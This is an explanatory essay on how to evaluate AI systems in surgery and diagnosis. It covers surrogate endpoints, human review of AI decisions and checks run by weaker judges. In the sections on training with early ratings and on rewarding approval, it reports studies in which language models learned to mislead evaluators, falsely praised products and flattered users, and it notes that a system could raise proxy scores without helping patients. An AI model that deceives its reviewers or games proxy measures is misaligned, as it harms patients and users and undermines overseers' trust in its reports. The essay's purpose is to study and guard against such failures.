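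The method would also need more testing before a registry could rely on it. Begun and colleagues set it to give about one false alarm in 40 years, but six sockets each triggered a single alarm within eight years, and the researchers think most of these are unlikely to be of concern. They also left out patients under 50, although manufacturers had designed resurfacing largely for younger people. The study may therefore understate how soon complete records could have revealed the problem.

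Even so, better statistics would have detected the problem only a few months sooner than the UK registry did, whereas the Australian registry had reported it two years earlier. One likely reason is data quality, since Begun and colleagues note that the UK registry probably missed many revisions in its early years. Another is that no statistical method can count failures that haven't happened yet. In Begun and colleagues' model, one type of metal resurfacing had the lowest revision rate of all the joint types for the first three years and the highest after about eight, so a supervisor who compared implants after two years would have preferred the one that later failed most often.

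### How many patients are exposed before the results arrive?

The number of patients treated before the first results are complete is the number treated each month times the delay in months. If a new surgical system performs 10,000 operations a month and the harm takes three years to appear, hospitals will have treated 360,000 patients before the first month's results are complete. If the system raises the risk of a bad outcome by 5 percentage points, it will cause bad outcomes for 18,000 of those patients. An increase of this size is realistic, since the gap in the LACC trial was 5.9 points after three years.

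Returning to the old software would protect new patients but do nothing for those already treated. A surgeon can't retrieve cancer cells that spilled two years ago, and a patient with a failing hip needs another operation. Each of the 360,000 patients would also need follow-up.

The calculation assumes that the harm stays invisible for the full three years. If the extra bad outcomes occurred at a steady rate from the day of surgery, supervisors of a system that treats many patients would notice them much sooner. Suppose 5% of patients normally have a bad outcome within three years, and the new system doubles this to 10%. After three months, hospitals that recorded every outcome promptly would have seen about 125 bad outcomes instead of the expected 62, far more than chance would explain. By then they would have treated 30,000 patients, 1,500 of whom the new system would eventually harm. Treating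 many patients quickly therefore helps supervisors find harm that begins early, but if the harm begins late, it only means that more patients are harmed.

A limited first release would again reduce the damage. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power takes about 430 patients on each version. If hospitals gave the new system to 430 patients and then waited three years, the rise would harm about 22 people instead of 18,000. But if the new system actually cut the risk by 5 percentage points, the same wait would keep it from almost 360,000 patients, and about 18,000 of them would have a bad outcome that it could have prevented. Because a wide release and a long wait can each lead to thousands of bad outcomes, doctors and regulators often look for an early measure to use in place of the late outcome.

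## Can early signals stand in for late outcomes?

A surrogate is an early measure that doctors use in place of a later outcome, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. Surrogates often give useful warnings of harm, but a good result on a surrogate is weak evidence that the late outcome will be good. The evidence is especially weak if an AI system works differently from the surgeons whose patients revealed the link between the surrogate and the outcome, or if its developers trained it to improve the surrogate.

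### What makes a surrogate valid

A valid surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that once a doctor knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment should add nothing to the prediction:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For scan results to stand in for deaths after cancer surgery, patients with the same scan result should have the same risk of death whichever version of a system operated on them. A new version could then change the death rate only by changing the scan results. According to *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, Prentice wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome.

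The table shows what can happen when the condition fails.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clear scan at six months | 700 | 850 |
| Deaths within five years after a clear scan | 70 (10%) | 170 (20%) |
| Deaths within five years among the others | 90 (30%) | 60 (40%) |
| All deaths | 160 (16%) | 230 (23%) |

With either version, patients with a clear scan are much less likely to die, and the new version produces more clear scans. A hospital that applied the old death rates to the new scans would expect deaths to fall from 160 to 130, but they rise to 230, a reversal statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The new version might remove more of the visible tumour while spilling cells too small for a scan to show.

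Prentice's condition can fail because the treatment affects survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes, it can also fail because something unrecorded affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, fitter patients tend to walk sooner after surgery and to live longer, so early walking predicts survival. But a stronger painkiller could get patients walking sooner without making them fitter.

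To check the condition, researchers need data on the treatment, the surrogate and the late outcome for the same patients. Once a hospital has all three, it no longer needs the surrogate to judge that treatment. This helps explain why the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

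### The heart drugs that suppressed a warning sign

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it was reasonable to hope that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with three drugs. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of them, encainide and flecainide.

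The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and recorded their heartbeats. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them, and the researchers randomised only these patients to either the drug or a placebo. Everyone in the drug group had therefore already improved on the surrogate. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial.

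The final analysis, which NEJM Clinician summarises, reported 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo. Other early signs would not have helped much, because non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups. Extra heartbeats may be mainly a sign of heart damage, which suppressing them would not repair, but the researchers could not explain how the drugs killed people.

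As with keyhole surgery for cervical cancer, it took a randomised trial that followed patients to the outcome itself to settle the matter.

### Combining several early measures

One response is to use many early measures, so that fewer effects can bypass them all. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine them. Researchers use old records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new trial and compare the average prediction in the two groups.

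Suppose old records show that a complication within 30 days raises the risk of death within five years by 8 percentage points, and that cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue raise it by 20 points. In a trial, a new version of a surgical system lowers the share of patients with complications by 5 percentage points but raises the share with cancer cells at the edge by 3 points. The index predicts that the five-year death rate will rise by 0.2 percentage points (−0.05 × 8 + 0.03 × 20). A hospital that looked only at complications would have expected the death rate to fall.

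The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** the two groups in the trial are comparable, as randomisation would ensure.
- **Surrogacy:** Prentice's condition holds for the early measures taken together.
- **Comparability:** the measures predict the outcome in the trial in the same way as in the old records.

Athey and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from the two datasets whether these assumptions are false. They also calculate how wrong the answer could be. If the new version could change the death rate by up to 2 points in ways the early measures miss, the predicted rise of 0.2 points could actually be anything from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 2.2.

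They tested the index on a 1980s job-training programme in California that randomly assigned welfare recipients in Riverside County to training or no training. Over nine years, training raised the employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set those late results aside, fitted a formula to data on 13,725 people at three other sites, and applied it to the first 18 months of results in Riverside. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, close to the measured 6.4. Assuming that the early gain would last gave 11.7.

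But an index based on only the first three months gave 1.1 points. The researchers could tell that 18 months was long enough because they already had nine years of results. Nobody would know how long is enough for a new kind of surgical system. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have worked in several studies. Such a library would be more useful for small updates to a familiar system than for a new design.

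Online companies have more experience with this problem than hospitals, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year and care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought short-term and long-term effects rarely go in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

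Early signals sometimes mislead, however. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. One participant described "metric gaming", in which a company notices that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification on day seven. Activity on day seven goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60. The participants also agreed that a surrogate tends to work only for experiments similar to those that produced it, and that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

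### Judging surgery from video

An expert can judge a video of an operation on the same day, long before the outcome is known. *Novel Assessments of Technical and Nontechnical Cardiac Surgery Quality* (Likosky, Yule and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2013 study by Birkmeyer and colleagues that tested whether such judgements are related to patients' outcomes. Ten experts rated one 25- to 50-minute video from each of 20 surgeons who did keyhole operations. The surgeons with higher ratings had fewer complications and deaths among their patients over two years.

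This result is striking because most surgeons would have to operate for years before anyone could learn much from their outcomes. But 20 surgeons is a small sample, and the better-rated ones may also have had better teams. The ratings also matched results from the preceding two years, so the study did not test whether they could predict later results. Likosky and colleagues planned a larger study to compare ratings of 36 heart surgeons with the results of about 7,200 operations.

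Software can now do some of this work. A team at Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles, built a system called Frame-to-Outcome, or F2O (Li, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025, *End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition*). It analyses video of the step in robot-assisted prostate removal when the surgeon tries to spare the nerves needed for an erection. This step takes about ten minutes and contains around 270 small movements, or gestures, such as peeling tissue or sealing a vessel with heat. The team trained and tested the system on 294 videos from 23 surgeons. A second model then used the gestures to predict which patients would recover erectile function within a year.

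Among 138 patients, the predictions were right 79% of the time (95% confidence interval 67% to 91%), compared with 75% when people had labelled the gestures. Patients did better when surgeons spent longer peeling and spreading tissue, and worse when they often used heat to cut or to stop bleeding. These accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients recovered, because if 70% did not, predicting that no one would recover would be right 70% of the time.

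It is also uncertain which gestures matter. The researchers tested 2,484 gesture features, so about 124 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Of the 50 features most strongly linked to recovery in each set of labels, 25 appeared in both sets. This overlap is good evidence that the software labels video much as people do. But both sets came from the same patients, so a chance link with recovery would tend to appear in both.

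*Surgical gestures as a method to quantify surgical performance* (Ma, Ramaswamy and colleagues), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, provides some support. Two teams built separate models. Given one patient who recovered and one who did not, the first team's model ranked them correctly 77% of the time using gestures and 69% using ordinary clinical information. The second team's model ranked them correctly 68% and 65% of the time, respectively.

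### Would the link hold for a different kind of operator?

Ma and colleagues also found that similar choices of gesture led to different recovery rates depending on the surgeon's experience. If the link between gestures and recovery varies even among human surgeons, it could easily differ for a machine, which would violate the condition Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Likosky and colleagues list steadiness, economy of motion and fluid handling of instruments among the qualities that experts rate in video. A human surgeon who has these qualities has probably done many operations and learned good judgement along the way. A robot could have perfectly steady hands on its first day and still cut the wrong structure, so its rating could be too high. The rating could also be too low if the experts mistook a better technique for an error.

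The gesture scores have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues suggest that using heat after peeling may be a sign of bleeding, which would partly explain why patients treated this way did worse. If a developer rewarded a system for using less heat, the system could improve its score either by preventing bleeding or by leaving vessels to bleed.

Even for human surgeons, nobody yet knows whether changing the gestures would change the results. In a Cedars-Sinai statement republished by Healthcare in Europe, Andrew Hung, the F2O study's corresponding author, said the goal is to identify the best techniques so that surgeons can learn from them. That aim is sensible, but it needs a trial that compares patients whose surgeons receive feedback on their gestures with patients whose surgeons do not.

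Some early signals depend much less on who operated. A severed bile duct or heavy blood loss injures the patient whether the operator is a person or a machine. Hospitals could use these signals from the first day, but they should compare video ratings with outcomes in the system's own patients before relying on the ratings. That comparison would take at least a year for erectile function, and it would have to be repeated for a new version that operated differently.

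### Training on ratings that come too early

Developers have a strong reason to train on early signals, because a system learns very slowly from results that take five years to arrive. Language models are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people rate answers before the consequences occur.

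The researchers trained chatbots to help people choose products in an online marketplace, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot had a full description of three options. The user, played by a larger language model, could learn the details only by asking the chatbot, and then chose one option or none. They measured how well the choice served the user, which they called true utility. An option that did not meet the user's requirement scored −1, choosing nothing scored 0, and a suitable option scored up to 1, depending on its price.

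In ordinary training, the user rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation. The new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), used a language model to simulate what happened next before the user gave a rating. For example, a customer might rate the chatbot after finding that the television they had bought lacked the resolution they needed.

The table gives marketplace results, first with simulated customers and then with 200 people in an experiment that used a different chatbot model.

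| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

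As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell below zero. An average true utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer wanted, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. Satisfaction also rose and true utility fell in the restaurant and course settings. Real people gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, so a supervisor who looked only at those ratings would have missed the difference.

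Liang and colleagues explain the result by noting that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess its consequences, and the chatbot can influence the guess by exaggerating. If the simulator doesn't receive the conversation, exaggeration can't change its prediction of whether the television is suitable, so even an inaccurate simulator can remove much of the incentive to mislead. When the researchers used the chatbot's own, weaker model as the simulator, true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

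They also prove that longer simulations bring the ratings closer to the truth. If an evaluator sees the outcomes of N steps, the error in comparing two systems is at most:

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

Here R is the difference between the best and worst possible result of one step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a step is one month and γ is 0.99, the error after simulating a year of outcomes could still be 88% of the largest possible difference between the systems, and after ten years it could be 30%. These are worst cases, but a short simulation still offers little protection against late harm.

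The formula covers only outcomes after the simulation ends, not errors in the simulation itself. These shopping tasks left little room for such errors because the researchers had a table of the correct answers. Nobody has such a table for how an unusual cut affects a patient's survival. The argument about incentives also does not address a difference between advice and surgery. A simulation can leave out a chatbot's exaggerations, but it would have to evaluate a surgical system's cuts. If it underestimated the harm of some unusual cut, training would favour that cut. A simulator built from human operations would probably be least accurate where the system departs most from human technique.

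Training on predicted outcomes can still work in simpler cases. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared two policies for targeting customers, one based on predicted revenue over 18 months and the other on actual revenue. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the two gave similar results, although the comparison had low statistical power. A policy that only decides which customers to target has few ways to raise predicted revenue without raising actual revenue. A surgical system makes many small choices in each operation, so it has far more ways to raise the predicted outcome without improving the actual one.

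### Which signals to use as alarms, and which to keep out of training

Supervisors can use almost any early signal as an alarm, since an alarm only starts an investigation. The most useful signals are harms that matter in themselves, such as deaths within 30 days, major bleeding and repeat operations. Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue are also a good warning sign. A real worsening on one measure is not always a reason to reject a new version of the system. For example, open surgery for cervical cancer causes more blood loss than keyhole surgery but has a higher survival rate.

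A signal is safer to use in training if improving it would help the patient even with nothing else changed. Preventing an early death would do so, but raising a video rating would not. Developers should therefore keep video ratings, gesture scores, predicted recovery and immediate satisfaction out of training where they can. Training on early injuries is more reasonable, but the results still need to be checked against late outcomes, because a system could reduce bleeding by removing less tissue and leaving some of the cancer behind.

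Keeping a measure out of training also means not using it to choose between versions. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, chance alone will put that score about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. The choice will also favour any version that raises its score in ways that don't help patients.

This rule has a drawback: early injuries are rare in skilled surgery, so a system may learn too little about technique from them. A developer might have no practical alternative to training on experts' ratings. In that case, the hospital should monitor the system with different measures, and preferably not tell the developer exactly how it calculates them. The same caution applies to surgeons' approval of individual decisions, because a system that learns to win approval may present its decisions more persuasively without improving them.

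## Does it help to have experts check each decision?

Hospitals that use AI for diagnosis or treatment usually have a clinician approve or overrule each recommendation. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this. The check works from the first patient, without waiting for outcomes. But it improves accuracy only if the clinician's overrides are right more often than wrong, and they weren't in several experiments where the AI system was better than the clinicians.

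### When an override helps

Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 errors but also overturns 8 of its 90 correct answers, so accuracy falls to 86%. This reviewer has some skill, since they overturn 40% of the wrong answers and only 9% of the correct ones, but accuracy still falls because there are nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

If a system is right with probability a, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share f of its correct answers, the review raises accuracy only when:

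c / f > a / (1 − a)

To improve the accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a correct one. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. The reviewer in the example is 4.5 times as likely. That reviewer would raise the accuracy of a 50% system to about 66% but lower that of a 99% system to about 91%. A check that helps when a hospital introduces it can become harmful as the system improves, even if the reviewer gets no worse.

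This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If the 4 corrected errors would have killed patients and the 8 bad overrides only delayed treatment, the review was worth having. A hospital also has to find out which overrides were right, and this is much harder for a surgical plan than for a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm or rule out.

### Radiologists who could overrule a better system

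In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to look for prostate cancer on MRI scans from patients whose biopsy results were known. In the first study, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. At least 30 days later, the researchers told the radiologists how accurate they and the AI had been, then gave them 100 cases, half of them new, with the AI's answer visible from the start.

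| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second study | Not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |

In the second study, the radiologists overruled the AI in about 22 of the 100 cases and were right in 35% of those. That makes about 8 good overrides and 14 bad ones, which accounts for the whole gap between 76.0% and 69.6%. Caution about missing a cancer probably doesn't explain the bad overrides, because the assisted radiologists also found slightly fewer cancers than the AI did. Telling them that the AI was more accurate didn't help much.

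A majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists scored 73.3% in the first study, which beat the AI, and 75.0% in the second, which did not. Few hospitals could spare eight radiologists for each scan. Consultant360's *Multinational Study* describes a larger experiment in which 61 radiologists from 17 countries read prostate scans. AI assistance made them more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

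Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why radiologists gain so little from AI assistance. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's, but did not make those estimates more accurate on average.

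The researchers trace this to two mistakes. The first is giving the AI's evidence too little weight. They estimate that the radiologists combined the evidence roughly as follows:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the number by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. If the radiologist's own assessment and the AI's prediction were independent, an ideal reader would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by ten. An ideal reader would then put the chance at 71%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would put it at only 35%.

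The other mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it comes from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Since 30% is above 10%, the radiologist takes the prediction as further evidence of disease and raises the estimate. But the AI has probably picked up the same shadow and given it less weight, which may be a reason to lower the estimate. The researchers calculate that this mistake points radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. It helps explain why radiologists became more accurate with the AI's predictions when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

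Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually assign a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The AI would take the cases it is confident about. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would be involved in only about half of the cases.

However, the correct answers in this study came from the pooled opinions of five specialist radiologists. If an AI system detected something that all five had missed, its finding would count as an error. The method therefore works for comparing an AI with ordinary radiologists, but not for judging an AI that outperforms every expert.

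### Physicians working with a language model

Better design can narrow the gap between AI alone and physicians using AI. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on written cases. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that physicians who used the same model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the clinician's. This version listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

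The researchers randomised 70 clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own answers. Those who saw it before answering scored 85%. The others scored 75% on their own, which served as the comparison without AI, and 82% after seeing the analysis. Some of that gain may have come from taking another look at the case. The AI alone had a median score of about 90% and a mean of 87%, and the mean is the fairer comparison with the clinicians' scores. The AI's lead over the clinicians could easily be due to chance, because its score comes from only 30 answers.

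On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis after giving their own improved their scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. This is good evidence that the AI helped the clinicians, but not that they would supervise it well. Their scores rose towards the AI's without passing them, so the trial provides no evidence that their judgement added anything to the AI's.

The trial also showed that an AI's second opinion may not be independent if the AI sees the clinician's answers first. Its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when it received them along with the case, but in only 3% when it went first. A surgeon who shows a system the surgical plan before asking for its view could therefore mistake a repetition of that plan for independent confirmation.

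### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for this bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

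Experts could have caught some of the errors. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a patient with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI advised the physicians that she had ALS, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test that was not in the information they had.

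Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points.

But the trial had no group without AI, so this difference doesn't measure automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, which probably raised its scores. If unaided physicians would have scored 73%, the flawed advice had no effect on average. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

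A 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues provides better evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians. It tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. They were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI than when they worked unaided. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

The radiologists gave too little weight to good advice, while Jabbour's clinicians trusted bad advice too much. Telling reviewers to trust an AI more, or to trust it less, would reduce one of these mistakes but increase the other, so reviewers need help recognising which answers are wrong.

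*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to help physicians judge when to trust an AI's recommendations. All 72 physicians in the trial could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which combined ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method is promising where other models can detect the error. But if one system is better than all the others, they might give it a red light on decisions where its judgement is better than theirs.

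Real errors also occur in far fewer than half of cases. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of a more accurate system's errors, and would also have to meet a higher standard.

### The case for removing the clinician

The strongest challenge to having experts check each decision is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five mental tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing according to guidelines. They also argue that where AI alone is consistently better than a person alone, adding the person makes the result worse. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves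 and physicians lose skill.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Emanuel and colleagues rely mainly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues partly blame algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among experts, to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some medical work by 2030.

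Two of the four authors have a financial interest in this conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The experiments with radiologists still support their central claim, even though epocrates reports that they make an exception for radiology, on the grounds that AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. AI alone has beaten physicians at reading prostate scans.

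But the claim is about averages, and the result can depend on who makes the final decision. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive and negative cases) was 74.3% for radiologists with AI support, 82.4% for the AI alone, and 84.1% when the AI made the decision with support from the radiologists. The gain over AI alone is small, but it suggests that an expert can contribute information without having a veto.

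### Three replies

One argument for expert checks is that clinicians know things the AI does not. Agarwal and colleagues found some support for this, since radiologists became about 4% more accurate when they could read the patient's history, which the AI never saw. They also calculated that an ideal combination of the AI's and the radiologists' judgements would have been more accurate than either alone. Clinicians' advantage may shrink as AI systems gain access to the same histories. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases, but argues that Emanuel and colleagues neglect what physicians offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment. Those other contributions are a good reason for patients to have a physician, but they don't justify letting the physician overrule a more accurate diagnosis.

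Somebody should be answerable to the patient, but that doesn't require a clinician to review every decision. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that AI cannot accept risk or own the outcome of a treatment, however accurate it becomes. But a hospital or a developer can be answerable for a system's results, just as a manufacturer is answerable for an implant.

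The most persuasive reply is that the tests were unlike practice, since most of the evidence comes from written cases or simulated patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The model was supporting clinicians, so the trial provides little evidence about autonomous AI. It does show that better scores on the steps of care may not lead to better health, and Ranji rightly asks for trials that measure outcomes in real patients.

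### Who takes the blame

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that having doctors check each AI decision shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who lack the time and information to take it on. In their example, a specialist examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Agreeing with the tool could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means extra paperwork and, if the tool is right, possible liability for a delayed diagnosis. A doctor in this position therefore has a reason to agree with the AI regardless of the evidence.

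Time is another obstacle. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study averaged 2.8 minutes per patient. At that pace, a system that advised on 400 patients an hour would need about 19 reviewers working without a break. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises an argument in *The Lancet* that time pressure and automation bias often reduce such review to cursory approval.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things clinicians need for their review to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its answers, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital can provide the last three by hiring staff and changing its rules, but it is harder to give a surgeon enough knowledge to judge a system that operates better than any surgeon.

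The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a more realistic arrangement proposed by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. In the short term, clinicians would have clear and limited duties. In the long term, regulators would test whether a system is safe without constant supervision. In surgery, the limited duties could be to stop an operation if it is on the wrong patient or the wrong side of the body, or if an instrument has failed. A nurse can recognise these problems without being able to operate. Such overrides would nearly always be right, so this check would rarely overturn a good decision, though it would miss subtle mistakes in technique.

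### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at the task they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

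A drop of 6 percentage points is large, but the study was observational, with 1,443 patients. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier, so the drop suggests lost skill but doesn't prove it. A surgeon who only watched a system operate would presumably lose more skill, since surgery depends on manual practice. That would weaken the review of each operation and the hospital's ability to take over if the system failed. Hospitals could have surgeons keep performing some operations themselves, but if the system is better, those patients would get worse care.

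### When training rewards approval

The AI mistakes discussed so far were accidental or planted. Training a system on its reviewers' approval can also make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes per item to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. On the questions, the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried, even when it was wrong.

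The models of 2024 are now old and the evaluators had little time, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current system would mislead a specialist. But later evidence supports the same conclusion. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction while making the advice worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, a fault caused partly by giving weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's account, says that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off" before the release. They had no measurement to support their concern, while the standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

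## Can weaker judges test answers without waiting for outcomes?

Reviewing a system's answers one at a time works poorly when the system is better than the reviewer, so researchers have looked for other tests that a weaker judge can run before outcomes are known. These tests can expose contradictions, bad arguments and claims that conflict with known facts, but they can't reveal facts about patients that nobody knows yet.

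Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer is a good case for trying out such tests, because doctors now know of a danger they didn't know about in 2012. Suppose a hospital had asked an AI system that year whether and how to operate on a woman with early cervical cancer, and the system had recommended keyhole surgery. The LACC trial later found that keyhole surgery raised the rate of relapse or death almost fourfold compared with open surgery. A good test would have exposed the mistake in 2012, or at least cast doubt on the recommendation.

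### Looking for contradictions

A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to related questions can all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. The supervisor chooses a rule that the true answers must obey. If the system's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, although the supervisor doesn't know which. For example, the woman's predicted risk of dying within one year cannot be higher than her risk of dying within five. The prediction also shouldn't change when someone rewords her referral letter. A supervisor who knows no surgery could run thousands of these checks in a day.

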